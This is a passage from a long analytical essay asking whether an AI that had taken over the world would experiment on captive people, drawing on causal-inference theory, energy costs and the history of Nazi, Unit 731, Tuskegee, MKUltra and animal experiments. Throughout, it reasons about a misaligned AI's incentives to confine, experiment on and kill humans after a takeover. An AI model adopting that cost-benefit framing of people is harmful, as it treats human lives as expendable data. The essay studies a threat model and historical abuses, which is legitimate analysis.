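If a health official gave the drug to everybody, 25 per cent would survive, and if nobody took it, 40 per cent would. An observer who saw only the bottom row would think that the drug more than doubled a patient's chance of survival, because doctors gave it mostly to people who were likely to survive anyway. Resistance is a hidden common cause, because it makes patients more likely both to get the drug and to live.

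A randomised trial would reveal this, because a coin toss unrelated to resistance would decide who took the drug. But an observer with the blood pressure records could get the same answer without a trial, by a method called adjustment. There are 19,000 patients with high blood pressure and 61,000 without. At the survival rates in the table, if all of them took the drug, 19,000 of the first group and 1,000 of the second would live, which is 25 per cent of the total. If none took it, 13,300 and 18,700 would live, which is 40 per cent. The observer could also find that giving the drug only to patients with high blood pressure would be better than either policy, with 47 per cent of all patients surviving.

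Adjustment works here although nobody measured resistance, because resistance affects the doctors' choice only through blood pressure. Suppose the doctors had also noticed that some patients looked sturdy, given them the drug for that reason, and written nothing down. Patients with the same blood pressure would then differ in ways that affected both their treatment and their survival, and adjustment would give a wrong answer. An AI could not detect this problem from the table. It would need either an experiment or some knowledge of how the doctors made their decisions, which it might learn from their letters.

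Experiments have limits too. In the same invented population, only about 2 per cent of the patients who died without the drug would have lived if they had taken it. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate this because they wrote the rules of the example, but no trial could measure it directly, because a trial cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

In another of their examples, half of the patients in a trial recover and half die, with or without a treatment. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have lived. Because those two groups are the same size, the trial comes out the same either way, and repeating it on more patients would not help. An AI with unlimited captives would face the same problem, and would need to know how the treatment worked in the body to solve it.

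### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost any system of causes and effects, complete knowledge at one of Pearl's levels leaves some questions at the level above unanswered. "Almost any" means that a system picked at random, with no one system favoured in advance, would have zero chance of being an exception. Ibeling and Icard (2021) use topology to reach a similar conclusion in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. They show that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of systems, the topological term for a negligibly small set.

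Bareinboim and colleagues note that neither more data of the same kind nor more computing time will answer a question at a higher level. So a superintelligence that knew only how often things occurred together could not work out all their causes by thinking harder.

The theorem applies to an agent that has data from the lower level and no other knowledge, and an AI would hardly ever be in that position. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as proof that causal inference is impossible. In the blood pressure example, the only outside knowledge needed was how doctors chose whom to treat. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short account of Pearl's scheme, notes that a researcher can answer a question about an intervention either by running a randomised trial or by calculating from a network of known causes. Where scientists know the mechanisms themselves, as they sometimes do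 in physics and molecular biology, they can simulate what an intervention would do.

An AI could also use other people's experiments. It could read a published report of a randomised trial without intervening on anyone, and the results would still come from an intervention. Medical journals contain many such reports, and companies have tested large numbers of website changes on visitors. Although the theorem can show that somebody must have intervened at some time, or must know enough about the mechanism not to need to, it cannot show that the AI has to repeat the experiment itself.

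### How many experiments are enough?

An AI that wanted to map all the causal relations among the thousands of interacting parts of a human body could need surprisingly few experiments. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) show that if an experimenter can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(*N*) + 1 experiments, with any fraction rounded down, are enough to find all the causal relations among *N* variables. In the worst case, that many are necessary.

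To study eight variables, such as sleep, diet, exercise and mood, the experimenter gives each one a different three-digit number made of zeros and ones, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose number starts with 1, the second randomises those with 1 in the middle, and the third randomises those with 1 at the end. Any two of the numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises one and leaves the other alone. That experiment shows whether the randomised variable directly affects the other. In a final round, the experimenter only watches, to find which pairs are directly connected. If two variables are connected and the randomised one doesn't affect the other, the other must affect it.

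For 1,024 variables, this takes 11 experiments, one of which is pure observation. An experimenter who could randomise only one variable at a time might need 1,023. With a limit of 16 variables at a time, the worst case would be 191 experiments.

The result depends on strong assumptions. There must be no hidden common causes, such as the natural resistance in the drug example. There must also be no feedback, which is common in the human body. For example, a rise in blood sugar releases insulin, which lowers it again. The way the experimenter selects subjects must not distort the results. And many human traits, such as age, cannot be randomised.

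Eberhardt and colleagues also assume that each experiment reveals exactly which variables are independent of one another in the whole population. Their result therefore gives the number of experiments needed but not the number of people, and one experiment might need thousands. That number depends mostly on how small an effect the experimenter is looking for. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 150 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in survival from 40 to 25 per cent. For a fall from 40 to 39 per cent, it needs more than 37,000 in each group. A laboratory with 10,000 captives could run the first trial but would be far too small for the second.

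### What a capable AI would already know

An AI that had taken over the world might already have much of the causal knowledge that such experiments would provide. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it can make good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to it. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

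Their proof works backwards from an agent's decisions to what it must know. In the valley, the AI switches from one policy to the other when the chance of cooperation passes 62.5 per cent. Someone who could vary the conditions and see exactly when it switched could work out the probabilities behind its choice. Richens and Everitt show that enough such changes let an observer recover the causes of everything that affects the agent's payoff. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may miss weak causes. They also used this method to recover causal models from the decisions of imperfect agents in simulated environments.

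The theorem requires good decisions under changes to every relevant variable, a demanding condition for any real agent. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a forecaster's prediction of the weather, but an AI that governed people would change them by its actions. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, that claims to do so. Richens and Everitt later wrote *General agents contain world models* (2025) with David Abel and Alexis Bellot.

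These results concern what a capable agent knows, not how it learned it, so they aren't evidence that a superintelligence must experiment on people. If an AI had gained control by dealing successfully with people in many unfamiliar situations, the theorem would suggest that it already understood the things about people that had mattered to its success. The effects it still didn't know about might then be mostly weak ones, which take the most subjects to detect.

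The theorem also applies only to things that affect the agent's payoff. After a takeover, an AI that wanted paperclips could make excellent decisions about them without knowing what causes depression.

### The cost of keeping captives

Captives would use very little of an AI's energy. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts, so food for 10,000 people would have to supply about 1 megawatt. Growing food takes far more energy than it supplies, and people also need heat, clean air and medical care. A generous allowance would be 20 kilowatts each, about twice what an average American uses for all purposes. That comes to 200 megawatts for all 10,000, which about 5 square kilometres of solar panels could supply in a sunny place.

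The Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, so 10,000 captives would use roughly one part in 900 million of it. This estimate leaves out the laboratory's equipment, but the argument would hold even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten.

Even an AI that wanted to turn all sunlight into paperclips could gain by keeping captives for an experiment. If the experiment had one chance in a million of showing it how to make 1 per cent more paperclips, the AI's expected output would rise by one part in 100 million, about nine times what it would lose by feeding the captives. It is hard to think of a fact about human beings that would help so much with paperclips, but the example shows how small an expected benefit would be enough.

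But even one part in 900 million would be too much to use if a substitute gave the same answer. The AI could use the best substitute first and then ask what captives would add. In the valley, after the AI had read the records, knowing the answer for certain was worth 1 point and the hamlet trial was worth nothing. A laboratory that offered an improvement like that 1 point could easily be worth its energy, but one like the hamlet trial would not be worth running even if captives took no energy. Arguments that captives would take almost no energy therefore don't settle the main question, which is whether they could still change what the AI did.

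Experiments on living people take time as well as energy. A study of how people age takes decades, so its results would come too late for an AI that has to act next year. A brain emulation might run faster than a living brain, but nobody knows how much power an accurate one would need. Captives would be more attractive to an AI that could wait, though it could also use the extra time to improve its substitutes for them.

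### Harmless and harmful interventions

In Pearl's notation, do(*X*) means only that somebody sets *X* from outside, which need not involve harming or confining anyone. The subject might be a volunteer, and the change might do her good. To learn how poor sleep affects memory, an AI could offer quieter bedrooms to a randomly chosen half of a town's bad sleepers, then compare how well the two halves remember things. If the bedrooms affected memory only by improving sleep, the result would be as sound as one from keeping good sleepers awake, at least for the people and amounts of sleep in the study.

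An experimenter learns much less about extremes from harmless interventions. Making bedrooms quieter won't show what happens to a person on the eleventh night without sleep. To find out, the AI could keep somebody awake for eleven nights or rely on a model built from milder experiments, animals and cells. The causal hierarchy theorem gives no reason to prefer experimenting on a captive, because a model of how the body works supplies knowledge that the theorem leaves out. Mathematics alone can't settle whether the model would be accurate enough, because that depends on human biology.

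## Experiments on captive people in the twentieth century

Between the 1930s and the 1970s, doctors and officials in Germany, Japan and the United States experimented on people who could not refuse or did not know what was being done to them. An AI that controlled people would face some of the same choices. The record shows why these experimenters used captives and how often they learned something they could not have learned otherwise.

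### The Nazi experiments

For *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism* (2016), Weindling, von Villiez and colleagues searched camp records, court files and several thousand compensation claims for people whom Nazi doctors had used in research by force. They confirmed 15,754 victims and listed 12,005 more whom they could not yet confirm. Of the confirmed victims, 2,956 were studied after death, mostly after being executed or killed as psychiatric patients. About 9 per cent of the other 12,798 died: 383 during an experiment and 781 afterwards, either from its effects or because the perpetrators killed them to stop them testifying. Most of the rest survived, many with severe disabilities.

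Some of the doctors worked on military problems, such as the greatest height from which a pilot could safely parachute. Others tested drugs against infections, and the malaria experiments at Dachau alone had 1,091 confirmed victims. Still others served Nazi racial policy, as when Horst Schumann tried to sterilise Jewish prisoners at Auschwitz with X-rays. Josef Mengele, also at Auschwitz, studied at least 618 twins.

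In the military work, doctors could go further with captives than with volunteers. In May 1941 a doctor on an aviation medicine course wrote that his colleagues regretted having had no "human material" for high-altitude tests. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, later took personal responsibility for supplying prisoners "who deserve only to die". The SS had already imprisoned these people and meant to kill many of them, so the researchers gave up almost nothing by using them. Researchers were scarcer than subjects. When the army called up medical scientists in 1940, the number of experiments fell.

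A prisoner who survived one experiment could be used in another. Weindling and colleagues traced a Polish priest, Leon Michałowski, whom the Dachau doctors infected with malaria in August 1942 and froze in October. Reusing him meant they needed one fewer subject, but his recent malaria made his results poor evidence of how a healthy pilot's body would cool.

### The cold-water experiments at Dachau

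German air force pilots who came down in the North Sea were dying of cold, sometimes after a ship had picked them up. In August 1942 the physiologist Ernst Holzlöhner and two other doctors, Finke and Sigmund Rascher, began putting Dachau prisoners into a tank of water at 2 to 12 °C, usually in flying kit. They recorded how the prisoners cooled and compared ways of rewarming them. According to an American army report, there were 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths. Rascher's assistant said there were 280 to 300 subjects and 80 to 90 deaths.

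The three doctors gave a scientific reason for using people. Their report argued that animals regulate their heat differently, and that fur makes it hard to apply results from animal skin to human skin. Pozos, in *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, goes through what they found. He is a hypothermia researcher and defends the data, but his account shows that most of the answers were available elsewhere:

| Question | Answer from Dachau | Another way to learn it |
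|---|---|---|
| Is fast or slow warming better? | Fast, in a hot bath | Animal experiments, including Russian work from 1894 |
| How quickly do people begin to cool? | Cooling curves | Records of American airmen rescued from cold water |
| Does drinking alcohol first slow the cooling? | No | Experiments on pigs, and later on volunteers |
| Does another person's body heat warm a victim well? | No | Experiments on volunteers some 50 years later |
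| At what body temperature do people die? | About 24 to 26 °C | None at the time |

The German military had settled on fast warming by 1942, the year the experiments began. Pozos also thinks that the doctors could have learned most of the rest by cooling air force volunteers 2 or 3 °C, with no risk of killing them.

The last row is the best case for the experiments. Pigs' hearts stopped only at 16 °C, so someone who relied on pigs would have been badly wrong about people. But the human figure is doubtful too. The text of the results puts death between 24.2 and 25.7 °C, while a German table of seven deaths, which Pozos reprints, has no temperature below 25.7 °C and several above 27 °C. No such figure marks a fixed limit of the human body, either. In 1999 Norwegian doctors revived Anna Bågenholm, a skier trapped under ice, by warming her blood outside her body after her temperature had fallen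 to 13.7 °C. That was far colder than the Dachau doctors reported, and her doctors learned from the accident while trying to save her.

### The dispute over the Dachau data

Military researchers took the results seriously at first. Leo Alexander, the army doctor who wrote the American report, urged air-sea rescue services to adopt hot-bath warming at once. He later decided the results were unreliable, according to the American science programme NOVA. Caplan (2021), in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, found that armed forces in many countries had used the results.

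Berger (1990), in *Nazi Science*, reviewed the project and found critical shortcomings in its content and credibility. As Pozos summarises the critique, the design was poor, the data were shoddy, and Rascher was a murderer whose work nobody could trust. A later article, *Ethics in scientific communication*, called the data worthless.

Pozos replies that Rascher worked with two trained scientists and that the air force relied on the results in wartime. He adds that the cooling curves of surviving prisoners resembled those of rescued American airmen, and that later experiments on volunteers confirmed the findings about alcohol and body heat. It is therefore too strong to call the results "worthless". But a reader could tell which Dachau results were right only after somebody had reached the same answers another way, and by then the Dachau results added little. Most of the unchecked results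 come from extreme cold, for which the experiments seemed most necessary.

Captivity also affected the results. The experiment was meant to protect well-fed pilots, but it partly measured the effects of a concentration camp. Starved prisoners cooled faster than the others, and the report noted that subjects who did not seem to care whether they lived lost heat faster than those who fought to survive.

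Prisoners also had strong reasons to cheat. In 1944 doctors at Dachau gave between 40 and 60 Roma and Sinti seawater to drink, partly to test a Viennese process that improved its taste but left the salt in. *Erwin Deutsch, the Eppinger Clinic and the legacy of the Second Vienna* describes how some of the men became so thirsty that they crept out of their rooms or sucked washing water from cleaning rags. The doctors could therefore easily be wrong about how much fresh water a subject had drunk.

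Ideology also led researchers to ask questions that weren't worth asking. The anatomist August Hirt had Jewish prisoners murdered so that he could build a collection of skeletons illustrating their supposed race. Careful measurement could not have made the collection useful, because the racial theory behind it was false.

These failures don't show that the work was all pseudoscience. Caplan judges that expert scientists ran the cold-water experiments and meant to produce valid data, but he attributes the experiments at other camps to "inept sadists". Weindling and colleagues place the experiments within mainstream German medicine, with support from respected institutes and funding bodies. *Mengele Medicus* points out that even Mengele had a leading geneticist, Otmar von Verschuer, as his mentor. In 2023, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* also rejected the idea that Nazi medicine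 was only pseudoscience by a few extremists. It found that some of the results had become part of ordinary medical knowledge without any mention of their origin.

### Unit 731

Unit 731 was a Japanese army unit that developed biological weapons near Harbin, in occupied Manchuria, from 1936 to 1945. The military police sent it prisoners, mostly Chinese, whom they suspected of spying or resistance. Its doctors infected them with diseases such as plague and anthrax, and dissected some alive to see how the infection had progressed. One of the unit's officers later testified that at least 3,000 prisoners had died. Many more people died when the army spread plague among Chinese civilians.

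The doctors wanted to know which germs would kill people and how best to spread them. Few people would have volunteered for such experiments, and ethical research, such as studies of natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, could have answered only part of the question. The unit also froze prisoners to study frostbite and found that warm water treated it better than rubbing, which the doctors could have learned by treating soldiers who already had frostbite.

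Capron (2006) explains in *Experimentation with Human Beings* that the United States decided not to prosecute after the war because it wanted to keep the data on biological and chemical agents secret. An American investigator reported in 1947 that the information had come cheaply, and that scruples about human experiments would have prevented American laboratories from obtaining it.

That is a strong endorsement from people who knew the field, but it shows only that they expected the data to be useful. The unit had destroyed its buildings and killed its remaining prisoners, so the Americans relied on preserved tissue and on the accounts of men bargaining to avoid trial. Since the results were secret, independent scientists couldn't check them. It is still unclear how much the Americans learned from them.

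### Syphilis in Tuskegee and Guatemala

The US Public Health Service ran the Tuskegee study in Alabama from 1932 to 1972 on people who could in principle have left. The study followed about 400 Black men with syphilis and about 200 without it, to see what the disease did if left untreated. The men were poor and had little access to doctors. The researchers told them they had "bad blood", offered free meals and burial insurance, and let them think they were being treated. Penicillin was a standard cure by the late 1940s, but the researchers withheld it and asked local doctors to do the same.

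This was mostly an observational study, and the researchers' main intervention was to keep others from treating the subjects. It had a precedent in a Norwegian doctor's 1929 study of Oslo patients whom an earlier hospital director had left untreated because he thought the remedies of his day did more harm than good. The Americans wanted to know whether the disease took a different course in Black people, as many doctors believed on little evidence.

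The Tuskegee researchers did not even manage to study untreated syphilis, because many of the men had received some treatment at the start, and some later got penicillin from doctors elsewhere, often for other illnesses. When men in the comparison group caught syphilis, the researchers moved them into the other group, which made the original comparison harder to interpret. The study did find that men with syphilis died younger, but by then doctors already had good reason to treat the disease.

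Researchers published reports on the Tuskegee syphilis study in medical journals from 1936 onwards, and few readers objected. The study ended after a whistleblower took the story to the press in 1972. Secrecy helped to protect the Nazi and Japanese programmes from criticism, but most of the doctors who could have objected to the Alabama study did not care enough about the men to do so.

In Guatemala between 1946 and 1948, American researchers deliberately exposed prisoners, soldiers, psychiatric patients and sex workers to venereal diseases (syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid) to test ways of preventing infection. A presidential commission reported in 2011 that they had exposed 1,308 people and that, according to records, 678 of them received some treatment.

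Some of the same researchers had earlier tried to infect prison volunteers in Indiana with gonorrhoea, after explaining the risks and asking for consent. They gave up because they could not infect the men reliably. In Guatemala they first relied on infected sex workers to pass on the diseases, but too few men became infected. They then used more invasive methods, such as putting infectious material on broken skin. Because they had captives, they could continue with a method that was failing. A better plan would have been to offer protection to soldiers who were likely to be exposed anyway. The researchers never published the results of the infection experiments. The work became public only after the historian Susan Reverby found one researcher's papers in a university archive.

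### MKUltra

The CIA, the American foreign intelligence agency, started MKUltra in 1953 because it feared that communist countries had learned to control prisoners' minds. It wanted drugs and other methods that would make people talk, forget or obey. MKUltra consisted of 149 projects at universities, hospitals, prisons and other places. Nobody knows how many people were experimented on, because the CIA's director had most of the files destroyed in 1973.

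Some of the CIA's subjects were prisoners at a federal hospital for addicts in Kentucky. A researcher there gave them LSD, in some cases every day for more than two months, and rewarded volunteers with the drugs they were addicted to. The CIA also wanted to know how an unprepared person would react, so its agents slipped LSD to people who had no idea they were in an experiment, including men whom prostitutes had brought to CIA-run apartments.

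Secrecy made these tests realistic but nearly useless. In 1963 the CIA's inspector general pointed out that the agents watching were not trained scientific observers and could seldom follow a subject for more than a few hours. They usually had no medical history of the subject and no comparison group. The head of the programme eventually concluded that the drugs' effects were too unpredictable to be useful in operations.

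The CIA also paid for work by Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist in Montreal whose patients had come to him for ordinary treatment. He had total power over them, and he tried to erase their habits of mind with long periods of drugged sleep and repeated electric shocks, and to create new habits by playing them recorded messages for days. Many patients lost years of memories, but Cameron had little success in giving them new ways of behaving, and the CIA learned very little it could use to control a person's mind.

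An AI trying to predict ordinary behaviour would have the same difficulty, because experiments on captives mostly show how people behave in captivity. They are better suited to questions about the body or about captivity itself.

### Is cruel research always worthless?

Research that mistreats its subjects can still produce good data, as hepatitis research did at Willowbrook, a New York state school for mentally disabled children. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, Saul Krugman and his colleagues deliberately infected children at the school with hepatitis. The parents consented, but the school was so crowded that some may have felt they had no other way to get a child admitted. Capron lists Willowbrook among the infamous abuses of vulnerable subjects. Krugman's team showed that there were two distinct kinds of hepatitis and that heated blood serum containing the virus could protect against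 one of them.

Willowbrook differed from the camps in ways that helped the science. The children were fed and received medical care, and the researchers kept good records and published their results for others to check. The quality of the data depended on these conditions, but a careful experimenter can provide all of them without treating the subjects as equals.

Researchers may not have needed to infect those children to gain this knowledge. In the 1960s Baruch Blumberg found a protein from the same virus while comparing blood samples from different populations, and researchers used his discovery to develop a vaccine. The virus was also already spreading through Willowbrook, so doctors could have studied children who caught it naturally. Infecting children deliberately let Krugman control the timing and dose, which probably produced clearer answers sooner.

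Using captives often saved researchers time, because they didn't have to find volunteers or wait for accident records to accumulate. In many of the cases that produced usable results, slower methods could have provided all or most of the answer. Knowledge available only from captives tended to concern extremes that no volunteer would accept, such as death from cold or from a weaponised disease. The experimenters often collected that knowledge badly, but the nature of the questions didn't make this inevitable.

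### Rules against using captives

In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg tried 23 people, most of them doctors, for the camp experiments and other medical crimes. Their judgment included ten rules, now called the Nuremberg Code. As Capron summarises them, subjects must give free, fully informed consent and be able to withdraw, and the risks must be small and proportionate to the aim. The code also requires that an experiment seek useful results that no other method could provide. Many of the experiments described here would have failed that requirement even if the subjects had agreed.

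Capron notes that the Prussian government in 1900 and the German national government in 1931 had already forbidden experiments without informed consent, though historians disagree about whether the 1931 rules were binding. These rules did little to protect people once the government wanted the experiments. The new code didn't stop the Guatemala experiments, which continued after the judgment, or the Tuskegee study.

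The revelations about Tuskegee led Congress to set up the commission that wrote the Belmont Report, published in 1979. The report bases research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. As a matter of justice, it warns researchers not to choose prisoners, poor patients or minorities just because they are easy to get and easy to manipulate. American regulations built on the report require a review board to approve most government-funded research on people in advance, and give prisoners extra protection.

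The philosopher Hans Jonas had explained in 1969 why such rules were needed. If benefit to society were the only standard, he argued, researchers would turn first to the people society could most easily spare, such as prisoners and the very poor. Jonas wanted researchers to begin with themselves and others who understood and shared the aim, and to use captive people last, if at all. Fethe (1993), in *Beyond voluntary consent*, objects that preferring committed volunteers adds little to the requirement of free and informed consent, and might even weaken it.

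Utilitarians, who believe people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, can reply to Jonas that abusing a few subjects can harm everyone else, because people who distrust doctors stop taking their advice and stop volunteering for studies. This is a good reason for a hospital to protect prisoners, but an AI that had already taken over would not need anyone's trust. Jonas also wrote that progress is "an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment", but an AI that wanted only paperclips would not see making more of them as optional.

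### What carries over to an AI

Nearly all of these experimenters had great power over people whose welfare mattered little to them. Many did not hate their subjects. The Tuskegee doctors seem to have regarded the men mainly as a source of data, and that was enough to keep the study going for forty years, until newspaper coverage ended it. Holzlöhner told a colleague he was amazed at how readily the prisoners obeyed. He did not mention that they expected to die if they refused. An AI could have the same indifference and even more power, and it would have no outside courts or newspapers to fear.

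Other causes of the abuses were more specific to people. Rascher wanted a university post and applied for several. Racial hatred determined who was sent to the camps and inspired some of the research. The war made doctors hurry. An AI need not have any of these motives, and without them it would probably run fewer pointless experiments and get better data from the rest. It could feed its subjects properly, keep complete records and repeat experiments whose results it doubted. The poor quality of much of this research is therefore weak evidence that an AI's experiments would fail.

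The Nazi air force could also have learned most of what it wanted from animals and volunteers, but it had no computer model of a human body. Even now, according to *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, new treatments that work very well in test tubes and mice often do nothing for people, so researchers eventually have to test them on human beings. If a superintelligence had much better substitutes, it would have less use for captives than any of these doctors had. Using captives also let human researchers avoid the need for consent, but an AI that did not care about consent would gain nothing from that.

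The purposes of these experiments are what apply least to a misaligned AI. The Dachau doctors wanted to save German pilots, and Krugman wanted to prevent hepatitis in children. Unit 731 and the CIA wanted to kill or control enemies. After a takeover, an AI would have few such reasons left to experiment on people unless its goals still referred to human health.

But the record suggests that even slight curiosity might be enough to make an AI experiment on people if it was going to kill them anyway. The Nazi doctors found it easiest to justify experiments on people whom the government already intended to kill. An AI that planned to kill everyone and use the Earth for something else would briefly be in a similar position. It would not have to breed subjects or house them for long, and it would lose nothing it wanted to keep when they died. If it still had questions about human bodies that its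 records couldn't answer, it might well experiment on some people before killing them.

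## What animal research shows about studying creatures in one's power

The doctors at Dachau and Tuskegee experimented on members of their own species. Researchers who work on mice or monkeys have a much greater advantage over their subjects than those doctors had, as a superintelligence would over people. Animal research is also legal and very common, so governments count the animals and record what laboratories use them for.

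### Numbers, species and purposes

Researchers estimated that 192.1 million animals were used for science worldwide in 2015. They converted official statistics from 37 countries to the European Union's definitions, then predicted totals for another 142 countries from how often scientists there published animal studies. This gave 79.9 million animals in experiments. The 192.1 million figure adds groups that the narrower definition omits, such as animals killed for their tissues.

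Predictions of this kind can be very inaccurate for a single country. Faunalytics' *How Many Animals Are Used For Science In Mexico?* describes a later study that put Mexico's total for 2015 at 484,235 animals, compared with the model's prediction of 277,689. Many of the animals missing from the prediction may have been used in classrooms or in unpublished research.

The newest official counts for Europe come from the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) and the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026):

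| | EU and Norway, 2023 | Great Britain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8.08 million uses | 1.32 million experimental procedures |
| Mice | 45% | 56% |
| Fish | 35% | 16% |
| Rats | 7% | 9% |
| Birds | 5% | 10% |
| Basic research | 34% | 54% |
| Applied research | 37% | 26% |
| Tests that regulators require | 13% | 19% |
| Severe suffering | 8.7% | 1.3% |

The EU species figures are shares of the 7.97 million animals that laboratories used for the first time that year. The other EU figures count an animal again each time a laboratory reuses it. According to EARA's *The 2023 EU figures on the number of animals used in research*, 6.42 million of the 7.97 million animals were in the EU itself. That leaves about 1.55 million in Norway, which has a large salmon industry. The British figures exclude 1.22 million procedures for breeding genetically altered animals.

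A mild procedure causes slight or brief pain, while a severe one causes a major departure from the animal's usual health and well-being. The EU has strict laws on animal research, but laboratories there and in Norway still recorded 703,461 severe uses in one year. Some tests are designed in a way that makes severe harm likely, such as those to find the dose that kills half the animals, where 61 per cent of rodent uses were severe. The European Commission advises against comparing severity between countries because they use animals for different purposes.

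### Harlow's monkeys

Most of this research is about the body, but some psychologists have used captive animals to study the mind. In the 1950s the American psychologist Harry Harlow was raising newborn rhesus monkeys away from their mothers, partly to keep his colony free of disease. He noticed that the infants clung to the cloth pads in their cages. At the time, many psychologists believed that babies became attached to their mothers because their mothers fed them.

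Harlow gave each of eight infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Four got their milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth one. Both groups spent most of their time on the cloth mother, and the monkeys fed by the wire mother went to it for little except milk. When Harlow frightened the infants with a mechanical toy, they ran to the cloth mother.

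Watching ordinary families could not easily have settled the question, because a real mother usually provides both food and touch, so Harlow had to separate the two. In later, much harsher experiments, he kept some infant monkeys completely alone for up to a year. Those isolated longest hardly played or defended themselves when they met other monkeys. He thought at first that the damage was permanent, but in the early 1970s he and his student Stephen Suomi found that monkeys isolated for six months recovered much of their social behaviour if they lived with younger monkeys, which clung to them instead of attacking.

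Doctors already had evidence that children needed more than food. In the 1940s the psychoanalyst René Spitz described how babies in a foundling home declined although the staff kept them fed and clean. But those babies might have been sickly to begin with. Harlow's experiments ruled out that explanation for monkeys, though not for children.

A later experiment tested whether children in institutions would do better in foster families, and it helped its subjects. In the early 2000s, American researchers in Bucharest chose at random half of 136 young children in Romanian institutions and found them foster families. The fostered children later did better on intelligence tests than the others, and those who had moved before the age of two gained most. The researchers could not tell whether food or touch mattered more, since a foster family provides both. But they learned whether to move the children,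 which was what a government most needed to know.

Raising subjects in captivity can also make them abnormal. The monkeys Harlow separated for their health grew up unable to mate normally, and many of the females that did give birth neglected or attacked their young. An AI that raised people apart from one another, to keep them free of disease and easy to measure, could end up studying people very different from those raised normally.

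### Seligman's dogs

Experiments on learned helplessness began by accident at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1960s. Two graduate students found that dogs given a long series of electric shocks later failed to escape new ones, even though they only had to jump a low hurdle. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes what Martin Seligman and Steven Maier did next.

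The researchers divided dogs into three groups. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group was paired with one in the first, and its shocks started and stopped with its partner's, whatever it did. The third group received no shocks. Later the researchers put all the dogs in the box with the hurdle. The first and third groups learned to escape, but the second did not. Since the first two groups had received identical shocks, the difference had to come from whether the dogs could stop them. Dogs that first learned to stop the shocks also kept trying to escape after a later series they could not stop.

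Seligman and Maier concluded that the second group had learned that nothing they did mattered. Researchers have since found similar effects in mice, rats and fish, according to the review *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*. They have also found them in people, using unpleasant noise or unsolvable puzzles instead of shocks. But *Animal models of major depression* notes that some rodents never become helpless.

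One problem was that the effect lasted only two or three days, which seems brief for a lesson about how the world works. Maier and others later worked mainly with rats, which could turn a wheel to stop shocks to the tail, and studied their brains. Prolonged shocks strongly activate cells in a part of the brainstem called the dorsal raphe nucleus. When a rat has control, a region at the front of its brain detects this and reduces the activity of those cells. Inescapable shocks no longer made rats passive when researchers disabled the brainstem cells, and stimulating the cells with drugs made rats passive without any shocks.

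Seligman and Maier now think they had the explanation backwards. Animals become passive by default after prolonged shocks, and they can learn that they have control. Both explanations fit the original dog results, because each of the three groups would have behaved as it did whether learning helplessness caused passivity or learning control prevented it.

Careful study of behaviour left a mistaken explanation in place for decades, and researchers corrected it only by interfering with living brains. This is a much stronger argument for experiments on living subjects than anything the CIA learned about the mind. An AI might face similar questions about people. But it would already know what researchers learned from the rats, and it would need some use for the right explanation, since the wrong one would have been enough to predict which dogs would jump.

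### Chimpanzees in American laboratories

American laboratories used chimpanzees because they are among people's closest living relatives. In the 1980s and 1990s researchers infected more than a hundred chimpanzees with HIV, but almost none became ill, which made them poor models of AIDS. The government had paid for a breeding programme and was left with hundreds of animals that could live for 50 years or more. It stopped breeding them in 1995 and made the halt permanent in 2007 because lifelong care cost so much.

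In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, judged that most current biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. It proposed that the government pay for such research only if no other model would do, researchers could not ethically do the experiment on people, and going without it would seriously slow or prevent important advances. The committee split evenly over whether researchers needed chimpanzees to develop a vaccine against hepatitis C, a virus that infects hardly any animals other than chimpanzees and people.

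The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, decided in 2013 to retire most of its chimpanzees and keep up to 50 in reserve. In 2015 the government classified captive chimpanzees as endangered, so researchers would need a permit to harm them. That November the agency decided to retire the reserve chimpanzees too, because scientists had shown almost no interest in using them.

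Chimpanzee research ended in large part because of cost and poor results, but ethics also changed the standard it had to meet. The committee asked whether chimpanzees were necessary, whereas researchers can usually justify using mice by showing that they are useful. An indifferent AI would consider only whether a subject was worth its upkeep, and by that standard the hepatitis C research might have continued.

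### Drug tests in the United States

In December 2022 Congress ended the federal requirement to test new drugs on animals before people. The law still allowed animal tests, but companies could offer evidence from human cells, computer models or other methods instead. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, published a roadmap for reducing animal testing. The *Progress Report* (2026) of NAVS, a group that campaigns against animal experiments, summarises the roadmap's aim as making animal tests "the exception, not the norm" within three to five years.

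The FDA's main argument was that animals are poor predictors of human responses. dpa-AFX's *FDA Achieves Goals In Reducing Animal Testing In Drug Development* (2026) reports the usual figure, that more than 90 per cent of drugs that pass animal tests never win approval. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of those drugs were safe but failed because they didn't work, which a safety test is not meant to detect. The figure also leaves out the dangerous drugs that animal tests kept from reaching people.

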